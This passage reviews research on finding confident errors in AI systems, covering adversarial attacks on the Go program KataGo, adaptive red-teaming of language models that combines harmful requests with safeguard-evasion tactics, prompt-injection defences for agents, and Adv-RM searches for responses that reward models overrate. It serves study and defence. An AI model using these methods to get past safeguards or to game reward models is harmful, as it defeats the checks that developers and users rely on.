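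Wang and colleagues trained the adversary to win, not to keep KataGo confident. KataGo's confidence may come from how it chooses moves. It favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, so it tends to avoid dangers that its network detects. This leaves an opponent mostly with dangers that the network rates as safe. If this is right, confident errors should be common among the exploitable failures of any system that acts on its own estimates.

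Ordinary use had not exposed the weakness either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

### Three defences and new attacks

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it began to win again, still using the ring attack. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, gave a likely reason why an early retrained network was still exploitable. The network had improved mostly in positions shortly before the capture, so an attacker could make the capture inevitable much earlier.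 It would need several more rounds of training to learn to handle progressively earlier positions.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defensive training, which by then had run for more than twice as long. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the latest KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design. New adversaries beat all three.

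The first six rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Go program | Adversary | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
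| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
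| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Only 50 of these games were played. Defensive training also helped, since attackers' later win rates were generally lower and took more work to achieve. But it did not produce a general understanding of rings. Each new ring attack could beat a network that had learned to stop the previous ones, even though people see little difference between the attacks and find none of them hard to defend against.

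Both teams suggested that training against a population of varied opponents might work better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, league training and PSRO, on a different two-player task. The resulting players were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but an opponent trained specifically to exploit each player still learned to beat it more than half the time.

### Adaptive tests of language models

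Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. For language models, the usual automated version runs a fixed list of prompts and counts the failures. An adaptive version uses each result to choose or write the next prompt.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, compared the two on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used three models in each adaptive round: a Challenger wrote a test, the Target responded, and a Judge decided whether the response was a failure. The tests fell into 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection, hallucination and excessive refusal. After trying each category once, the system mostly chose categories by Thompson sampling. For a category $r$ with $n_r$ tests and $f_r$ failures so far, it draws a random number

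$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with no failures in ten tests draws 0.08 on average, so it rarely wins. One with five failures in ten averages 0.5. So does an untested category, but its draws can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives it a good chance of selection until there is evidence about it. The uncertainty here is the tester's, about where failures are, and has nothing to do with how confident the Target is in its answers.

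Adaptive testing produced a higher failure rate than replay for every Target with a baseline. The gap was largest for agents using simulated tools, where replay found almost no failures. In a further experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the Target, replay produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge, while adaptive runs produced rates between 8.1% and 77%. In the main experiments, each run had a budget of 1,000 rounds for text and 3,200 for agents, with about three model calls per round.

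These gaps arise partly because the adaptive runs could move to categories that the original prompts barely covered. On one set of cases, most of their tests targeted poor statements of uncertainty and errors that build on earlier errors. These are real failures but not necessarily the worst ones. Zhang and colleagues also give no confidence intervals.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. They started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics for getting past a model's safeguards, collected from the internet. There are over 8 trillion ways to combine a request with two tactics. An existing method picks combinations at random and gives them to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. Zymet and colleagues used the same material and attacker but trained a small network, during the test,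 to predict which combinations would succeed. They ran one version that favoured exploration and another that favoured combinations likely to work. Each had 10,000 attempts per model.

| Target | Random combinations | Adaptive, favouring exploration | Adaptive, favouring success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

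Only the selection method changed, so the gains must come from learning where each model is weak. The relative gains were largest for the model that random combinations broke least often.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of finding vulnerabilities in an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the same number of queries for each. The paper's adaptive search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for an earlier automated attack, 18 for fixed templates and 12 for human experts.

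Stronger models have widened the gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts that disguised harmful requests in preset ways succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was much less vulnerable than Fable 5 on child safety but much more vulnerable to simple persuasion, where the success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The results for Fable 5 therefore did not hold for the next version.

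As in Go, training against an adaptive attacker makes a system less exploitable but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model together with an attacker that kept adjusting to it. Three established adaptive attacks succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model, and 7% to 25% of the time after training.

These studies show that adaptive search beats fixed tests and random selection at finding failures in language models. None of them compared it with a ranking by uncertainty or showed that the failures were confident errors. The evidence that adaptive search finds confident errors comes from Go.

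### When a search finds nothing

Random testing gives useful information even when it finds no failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary inputs all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of ordinary inputs fail. A tester can't draw this kind of conclusion from an unsuccessful adversarial search, because its inputs are not a random sample.

In the nine-round Go experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly, so the versions of KataGo they faced looked robust. The ninth-round adversary then beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. A tester could make a similar mistake with the final version of KataGo. If they had only the separately trained adversary, they would have seen it win 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and might not have guessed that another adversary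 could win 42% at sixteen times as many visits.

With language models, the measured failure rate depends heavily on which model writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried all seven models as Challenger against the same Target, so differences in the rate don't reflect differences in the Target's safety. Averaged over the Judges, the failure rate was 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as Challenger and 58% with GPT-5.5.

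One reply is to measure the effort that an attack needs, as Timbers and colleagues suggested. Tseng and colleagues count a Go program as more robust if training an adversary that beats it takes more computing. A team could compare that amount with the computing a real attacker could obtain. But the least computing that any known attack needs is only an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that needs less. The ninth-round adversary took 26% as much computing as the defended KataGo, while the separately trained one took under 5% and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

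The computing needed to find attacks also limits the defender. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so the searches determined how many attacks KataGo could learn from. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, reports single runs because even one was expensive. One success shows that an attack is possible, but single runs give little evidence of how much the success rate varies. The attack reruns its search against whatever defence is in place, so retraining a detector only starts another round. The strongest defences restricted where the inputs to an agent's tools could come from instead of trying to detect malicious text, so safety depends less on having found every attack.

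### Searches that keep finding the same failure

A search that learns from success tends to return to whatever worked. In one 99-round CART run, the first 12 tests found no failures, the thirteenth found one, and 58 of the 87 tests after the initial survey went to two categories. All nine adversaries in the iterated Go experiment used rings. A team could use all its tests on one failure region and learn nothing about the others.

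The usual remedy is to reward variety. Wei and colleagues require a search to cover its threat categories, and they measure coverage as the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold for failure. They also penalise prompts that are too similar. Without these constraints, their search repeated one template and missed whole categories. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for many different situations in which a game-playing system does badly. It needs no training, so it takes much less compute than the approach used against KataGo.

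Changing the starting point can also help. Tseng and colleagues found the attack without a ring by starting from an early adversary that had not yet settled on rings. The attack led KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rules then prevented KataGo from taking one back. But in experiments by Zymet and colleagues, the version that explored more had far fewer successes. And requiring a search to cover every category doesn't help find kinds of failure that nobody listed.

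Repeating a known type of attack can be useful. Successive ring attacks showed that KataGo's defensive training had dealt with particular examples but left the failure region exploitable. A search that avoided rings would have missed this.

### Judges that make mistakes

In Go, the rules determine who won, but most language-model tests need another model to judge whether a response is a failure. A search that optimises against this judge will also find responses that the judge misclassifies.

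Wei and colleagues' automatic detector was 89% accurate. Suppose it checks 10,000 responses, of which 100 are real failures, and is equally accurate on good and bad responses. It flags 89 of the real failures and 1,089 acceptable responses, so fewer than 8% of the responses it flags are real failures. People therefore have to confirm the findings, which uses up some of the review budget that automation was meant to save. They can discard the false alarms, but they never see the 11 failures the detector missed, and the search gets no signal to explore near those failures.

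In CART, the failure rate with GPT-5.5 as Challenger ranged from 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as Judge to 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven Judges gave similar, low rates on the fixed prompts, so strictness alone doesn't explain the range. Each verdict affects which tests come next, so small differences between Judges can lead the search to different tests. Six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9% of them. This suggests the verdicts were consistent, but the reviewers were also language models and may have shared the Judge's errors.

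Some tests avoid the problem by using a check that doesn't rely entirely on a model's judgment. The agent tests in CART used simulated tools and planted a marker in some of the material the agent read. The marker showed whether the agent had followed a malicious instruction.

### Inputs that nobody would meet

An intensive search may find failures that would never occur in practice. For example, a weakness that takes 2,223 GPU-days to find seems unlikely to be an everyday risk.

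However, an attack that is hard to discover can still be easy to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. *Human games* reports that Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, had a two-stone head start when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. People also used the ring attack to beat several other Go programs, including ones whose networks the public cannot inspect.

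The objection is stronger when no opponent or optimiser is acting on the system. Zhang and colleagues warn that their failure rates come from a search that deliberately returned to weak spots, so they do not measure how often the models fail in use. If a team only wants to reduce errors for ordinary users, one common mistake may matter more than a hundred strange failures found by search.

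## The case for checking confident predictions

Some confident errors occur on ordinary inputs and can be found without an attack. In the first section's example of 10,000 outputs, selecting outputs for review by uncertainty missed all 90 errors among the 9,000 confident outputs.

Labeling 1,000 of the 9,000 confident outputs at random would find about 10 errors, while labeling 1,000 of the least certain outputs would find 300. The case for checking confident outputs therefore depends on whether their errors cluster. If 60 of the 90 confident errors share a feature that only 200 outputs have, a reviewer who notices the feature can find all 60 by labeling those 200 outputs, and an opponent can use the same feature to keep producing new errors.

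### Paying people to fool a classifier

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), worked on classifiers that keep advertisements off offensive web pages. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer who samples at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier rated harmless. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. A firm usually never finds out that it missed a hateful page, unlike a fraudulent payment, which cardholders report.

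Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers online to submit web addresses that the classifier would get wrong. They paid one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each real error. Trusted reviewers decided the right answer. The first design worked badly because workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Showing them the classifier's answer immediately fixed that, but they then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, which are easy to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the task in two, so that one group looked only for offensive pages rated harmless. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

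Student reviewers used a standard quality check, which divides the confidence scale into equal bands and samples the same number of pages from each. They found errors in 9% of pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for an adult-content classifier. Among the workers' submissions, the rates were 27% and just over 25%. The classifier was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, whereas most errors from the standard check were close to the decision boundary.

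These percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the figures leave out the pages they tried but didn't submit. Attenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard check would have found more errors if it had sampled more low-confidence pages, though fewer of those errors would have been confident ones.

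The errors the workers found also had a pattern, which matters more for exploitability. A new model trained on some of these errors classified the rest well, which would be impossible if they were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the standard check, as did a model trained on the standard check's errors when tested on the workers'. The two methods had evidently reached different parts of the web, and in the workers' part, people with no training could find regions where the original model failed.

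*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that gives workers more guidance. The method learns simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to contradict it.

### Learning which groups to check

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, replaced the workers' intuition with an algorithm that chooses among inputs a team already has. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. The team first picks an answer that causes problems when it is wrong, such as "positive review", and keeps the inputs to which the classifier gave that answer with more than 65% confidence.

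The algorithm then divides these inputs into groups that a person can describe. Each description is a short list of conditions, such as a review containing one word and lacking another. A standard pattern-mining program generates candidate descriptions. Good candidates cover inputs that are similar in content and confidence and differ from the inputs in other groups. At each step, the algorithm adds the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to its penalty for poor fit and length, until every input has a group.

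Choosing which group to check next is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best. The algorithm starts with one label from each group. After that it picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_k N_k}{N_i}},$$

draws a random input from it, and asks a person for the right answer. $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from the group so far, where an error earns 1 and a correct prediction earns 0, less a small charge for the reader's time. $N_i$ is the number of labels spent on the group. Suppose 16 labels in one group have found four errors and four labels in another have found none. Ignoring the charge, the first group scores 0.25 + 0.61 = 0.86 and the second scores 0 + 1.22 = 1.22. The algorithm goes to the second group, because four labels are too few to rule it out.

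Labeling an input removes it from its group, so a group with many errors eventually runs out of errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give old labels less weight as the group shrinks. A label collected when the group had 100 inputs left counts half as much once 50 are left.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of 10,000 sentences about films, 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photos of cats and dogs, with a limit of checking 20% of the confident predictions. For the photos, they trained the classifier only on black dogs and on cats that were not black, so it learned to label pale dogs as cats. The method put white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats into separate groups. It repeatedly sampled from the brown dogs, checked every white chihuahua, and rarely checked the white cats, which the classifier usually got right.

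On all four datasets, the method's total reward came closer to the best possible than that of any rival. The rivals were random sampling, two methods that picked the inputs least like the training data, and uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling could choose only from predictions above 65% confidence, so it was not tested on the inputs where it normally finds most errors. The test also favoured clustering, because in three of the four datasets Lakkaraju and colleagues created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The errors in the fourth dataset, Amazon, arose from an ordinary mismatch between the electronics reviews used for training and the book reviews used for testing. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that no such method can beat a blind search if confident errors do not cluster, or if the available features cannot describe the clusters.

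Another weakness is that the bandit's reward is the same for the tenth error of one kind as for the first of another. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, report that most of the first five errors the best bandit policy found among the cat and dog photos were striped tabbies near a cage. They proposed scoring a set of errors by how much of the test data lies close to at least one of them, with more weight on data where the classifier is confident. A search designed for this score beat the bandit by 24% to 46%. The bandit also did worse than uncertainty sampling, though it was built for a different goal.

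### How many errors confidence predicts

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each dataset. Uncertainty sampling beat Bansal and Weld's search on their own score. That score gives credit for errors near confident predictions even when the errors had low confidence, so a method can score well by collecting many easy errors.

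Their main objection applies to the whole approach. A prediction with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. If a reviewer checks 100 such predictions and finds ten errors, the classifier has behaved exactly as it said it would, and anyone using it could have planned for that. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that confidence predicts. For a set $Q$ of checked inputs with confidence $c_x$, the observed-to-expected ratio is

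$$\frac{\text{errors found in }Q}{\sum_{x\in Q}(1-c_x)}.$$

The table shows this calculation for 100 labels. The last column gives the chance of finding at least that many errors if each prediction's confidence equals its probability of being correct.

| Confidence | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | 35 | 1 | 54% |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
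| 95% | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 15 | 3 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |

If a model makes 35 errors on 100 inputs at 65% confidence, its error rate matches its confidence, so the errors reveal nothing new. At 95% confidence, only five errors are expected. Fifteen are very unlikely to be luck, and if the inputs are alike, the errors show a region where the model fails. The ratio of actual to expected errors can mislead on its own at very high confidence, where a single error can produce a ratio of 10 and could easily be chance.

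A well-calibrated classifier can still be wrong more often than its confidence implies on a group of similar inputs, because calibration is an average. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 outputs at 95% confidence are wrong. Fifteen of those errors could fall among 100 similar outputs. A random check of 100 outputs would find about five errors, while a search that targeted the similar ones would find 15.

The objection is convincing for a team that wants to know whether it can rely on the confidence scores. It is weaker when the concern is an opponent, who gains just as much from an error that the scores allowed for. The 90 errors at 99% confidence in the first section were exactly as many as expected, and an opponent could have repeated any of them. A ratio of 1 shows only that the search found no group where errors were more common than the scores implied, so the system could still be easy to exploit.

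Maurer and Bennette designed a search that targets overconfidence. It rewards each error by $\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$, where $c$ is the classifier's confidence, so an error earns 1.2 at 70% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. It subtracts a penalty when much of the data is far from any error found. After each label, it refits a simple statistical model that predicts which remaining outputs are wrong. With 100 labels, its median ratio on the cat and dog photos was 1.6 times that of either the bandit or uncertainty sampling. It also did best on the Amazon reviews. On the two sets of film sentences, all the methods did about equally well, because the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, where uncertainty sampling starts. A team rarely knows in advance where its classifier is most overconfident.

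### Adversarial distance

The methods so far need labels before they can learn where the errors are. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, found a signal that requires none. They attack every image in the test set and measure how large a change it takes to alter the classifier's answer. The attack starts from a version so distorted that the answer has already changed, then moves back towards the original image while keeping the changed answer. If $x'$ is the closest version it reaches, the adversarial distance is

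$$\text{AdvDist}(x)=\text{MAE}(x,x')-F(\hat p_x),$$

where MAE is the average change per pixel and $F(\hat p_x)$ is the change that images with the same confidence usually need. A strongly negative value means the answer was easier to overturn than its confidence suggested. Reviewers label the images with the lowest values first.

The argument for checking confident predictions is that a classifier sometimes bases a confident answer on a superficial feature, such as a light colour, when the image also contains good evidence for the right answer. A small change can remove that feature. In one photo, the classifier called a dog a cat, apparently because of a pale hand. After a slight alteration, it answered "dog" and relied on the dark nose.

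Bennette and colleagues tested this on images of cats and dogs, faces, and footwear. They first adjusted each network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data, so that errors would not simply reflect poor calibration. Each of 1,000 runs used 2,000 confident predictions and 50 labels. On the cats and dogs, where the classifier was only slightly overconfident overall, the search found four times the expected number of errors after 20 labels and more than twice the expected number after 50. Random sampling, uncertainty sampling, the bandit and Bansal and Weld's search all stayed close to the expected number. The first errors the search found were mostly pale dogs or dogs on pale backgrounds, which is consistent with the classifier's training data, which contained no black cats.

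Uncertainty sampling still found more errors in total. The fairest comparison for adversarial distance is random sampling, because the two methods chose predictions with similar confidence, and adversarial distance found more errors. A ratio above one on inputs selected by a search shows that the search found something the confidence scores did not capture, although, as Bennette and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the classifier is overconfident in general. Adversarial distance is itself a kind of uncertainty estimate, so its success is evidence against relying on the classifier's own confidence, not against using uncertainty as a guide.

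The original attack works only on images. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other data by training a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence, then using that network to choose which way to push each input. On a task that separates nasal from oral speech sounds, the ratio was about two. On film sentences, where the classifier showed almost no overconfidence, it was about one, and the other methods scored below one. These classifiers used at most ten input features, and Bennette and colleagues expect confidence to be harder to imitate with more. They did not test classifiers trained to resist attacks, which a team worried about opponents would probably use.

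### Language models

Teams now use language models to label training data, which may be making confident errors more common in the systems trained on it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. When people had labelled the training data, the classifiers made 2% to 14% of their errors with over 90% confidence. The share was 11% to 30% with labels from a GPT model and 21% to 39% with labels from a Qwen model. A team that reviews only uncertain cases would therefore miss more errors after switching to machine labels, even if the total number of errors stayed the same. Almost every classifier got a few items wrong because their meaning was ambiguous, so some apparent confident errors are disputes about the correct label.

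For language models, the method most similar to the bandit is a search for gaps in factual knowledge. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, start with 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs and have GPT-4o write questions about each. When the model being tested gets more than half of the questions on a paragraph wrong, they test it on similar paragraphs next, and they drop any starting point that leads to few errors. The error rate averaged 38% across eight models, compared with 30% for an earlier automated method, and rose as the search went on. This suggests that factual errors cluster by subject. However, the search doesn't use the model's confidence, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were confident.

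Adversarial distance may not carry over to language models, because it depends on wrong answers being easier to overturn than right ones. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions. The model got 36% wrong, and it had stated at least 80% confidence in more than half of those wrong answers. Okutomi then took 40 questions the model had confidently got wrong and 40 it had confidently got right, ran them through three smaller open models with random noise added, and measured how far the models' internal states moved. The two sets showed no clear difference. This evidence is indirect, because the smaller models may not have made the same mistakes, and random noise is a weaker test than an attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a different answer.

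The same experiment compared ways of choosing where to intervene. Okutomi gave the model a second prompt that told it to criticise its answer and allowed it to abstain, then measured how much this helped in each of 11 subject areas. The error rate from human-checked answers predicted which areas would benefit more (a rank correlation of 0.85), but entropy computed from the model's stated confidence did not (−0.07). Some of the correlation with error rate is to be expected, because areas with a high initial loss have more room to improve, and both figures are imprecise because they rest on only 11 areas.

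A team can use the confident errors it has found to look for others. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked people and GPT-3.5 to explain why a smaller model had made a confident error, guess at related errors that nobody had found yet, and write new training examples for both. Retraining on the examples people wrote reduced confident errors by 16%, and retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced them by 22%, with accuracy about the same.

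## The case for steering an adversarial search by disagreement

Bennette and colleagues' adversarial distance used an attack to estimate uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate can also guide an attack. People who favour this approach accept that disagreement among models is a poor filter on ordinary outputs, where it is usually small and may reflect accidents of training, such as the order of the examples. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, for example, that Gleave and Irving's ensembles did no better than random selection at choosing data for training reward models. But a search can generate outputs on which two models disagree far more than usual, and when two models give the same output very different scores, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

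### How Adv-RM works

The clearest example is Adv-RM, a method from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) for finding responses that a reward model overrates. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model to write responses that get a high score from the target reward model and a very low score from a second reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues first put both models' scores on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The obvious goal would be to maximise the spread between the two scores, but both models might then rate a response as good and differ only on how good. They therefore trained the attacker to maximise

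$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the target.

The attacker earns this reward only if $R_1$ exceeds the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, it gets $R_1$ minus a large penalty.

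The method then keeps only the responses that pass the threshold and whose value of $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses. It pairs each of these with an ordinary response that the target rated above average, and labels the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data, trains a new reward model on the result, and starts the attack again on the new model.

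Nobody checks the labels on these pairs. If the second model mistakenly gives a good response a very low score, that response enters the training data as a bad one.

### Ordinary responses and searched responses

To measure quality cheaply, Bukharin and colleagues replaced human judgement with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained two smaller reward models on its preferences, showing each the same data in a different order.

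The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses, so ranking them by disagreement would have given a reviewer almost no information about their quality. Among the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variance in quality. The target gave similar scores to both sets, so a difference in scores does not explain why the correlations differ.

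However, "disagreement" here means $R_1-\lambda R_2$ rather than the plain spread between the scores. With $\lambda$ around 10 and similar scores from the target, most of the variation must come from the second model. The correlation of −0.70 therefore mainly shows that when the second model gave one of the attacker's responses a very low score, the response was usually bad. The attacker's responses also covered a wider range of disagreement, which tends to strengthen a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. This doesn't count against the method, because the search is meant to produce large disagreements. But it suggests that penalizing disagreement during training, a common use of ensembles, would add noise while disagreement is low.

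### How often the attacks succeeded

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with simple over-optimisation, which trains a language model to maximise the target's score well past the point of best results. They also tried TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's response to one that was actually better. In the synthetic setting, they added a strict test that required the target to score the response above average when the response's true score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

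| Target | Who judged quality | TextFooler | Over-optimisation | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic model | Larger reward model | 9.6% | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Small synthetic model, strict test | Larger reward model | 0% | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Skywork 27B | People | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | People | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron 340B | People | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

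Over-optimisation mostly produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. High-scoring responses are usually good, so a search that only maximises the score finds few failures unless it runs for a very long time. Adv-RM avoids the good responses by also seeking a low score from the second model.

The human results come from four annotators, who judged 50 responses per method without knowing which method produced them. The failures were easy for people to spot. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses with no punctuation. AI judges were less reliable. Llama 405B judged 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron successful, while people judged 83% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool AI judges too.

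An attack on one reward model rarely worked on another. Attacks transferred weakly to or from Skywork and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the method keeps only responses that some other model scores low.

### Why plain disagreement is a weak target

Bukharin and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method. Strict success fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold. If they made these changes cumulatively, equal weights caused the drop from 73% to 16%. The threshold probably matters because, without it, the attacker can do well by writing responses that both models correctly score low.

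To illustrate the effect of the weights with invented numbers, suppose that both models give an ordinary response a score of 0, which makes the threshold 0, and that $\lambda$ is 10.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Plain disagreement | $R_1-R_2$ | $R_1-10R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both models score it high | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −16 |
| B: only the target scores it high | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
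| C: only the second model scores it high | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −11 |
| D: both models wrongly score it high | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −27 |

With equal weights, the attacker gets the same reward for A, which is probably a good response, as for B, which is probably a failure. It can increase its reward just by raising the target's score, often most easily by writing better responses. With a weight of 10 on the second model, B gets a far higher reward. Plain disagreement is an even worse guide, because it gives C the same value too, even though the target does not overrate C.

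A team that wants to find overrated outputs should therefore look for those that the first model scores high and the second scores low, and give most weight to the low score. The second model then acts as a judge that takes little compute, and the search can be no more reliable than that model's low scores.

Response D is a shared error, and it has the lowest value under $R_1-10R_2$. Training moves the attacker away from such errors, so a longer search of this kind would be no more likely to find them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss failures that fool every reward model. An optimiser that maximises an ensemble's average score tends towards shared errors instead. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that the error common to all the members shifts the average, and that a search can exploit it.

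### What retraining achieved and what it cost

After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Language models could then be trained against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. Their peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was protection against reward hacking. Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's responses made the results worse, probably because the responses were too similar to each other.

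The whole process took 672 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for standard training. Each round took about as much computing as standard training, with about 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model.

KataGo's training also stopped a particular attack, but retrained adversaries then beat KataGo. Adv-RM retrains its attacker in each round, which is a harder test than repeating old attacks. But every round searches for the same kind of failure, one that a second reward model scores low.

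### A search without a second reward model

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) attack a reward model without comparing it to another. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a language model trained to write good responses. At each step they take its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose one that lowers the reward model's score, while also trying to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses that score too high, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score.

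They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins, so the search begins where the model is most confident. On two datasets, the search was better than random changes or prompts based on specific attributes at finding underrated good responses. It did about as well as those methods at finding overrated bad responses.

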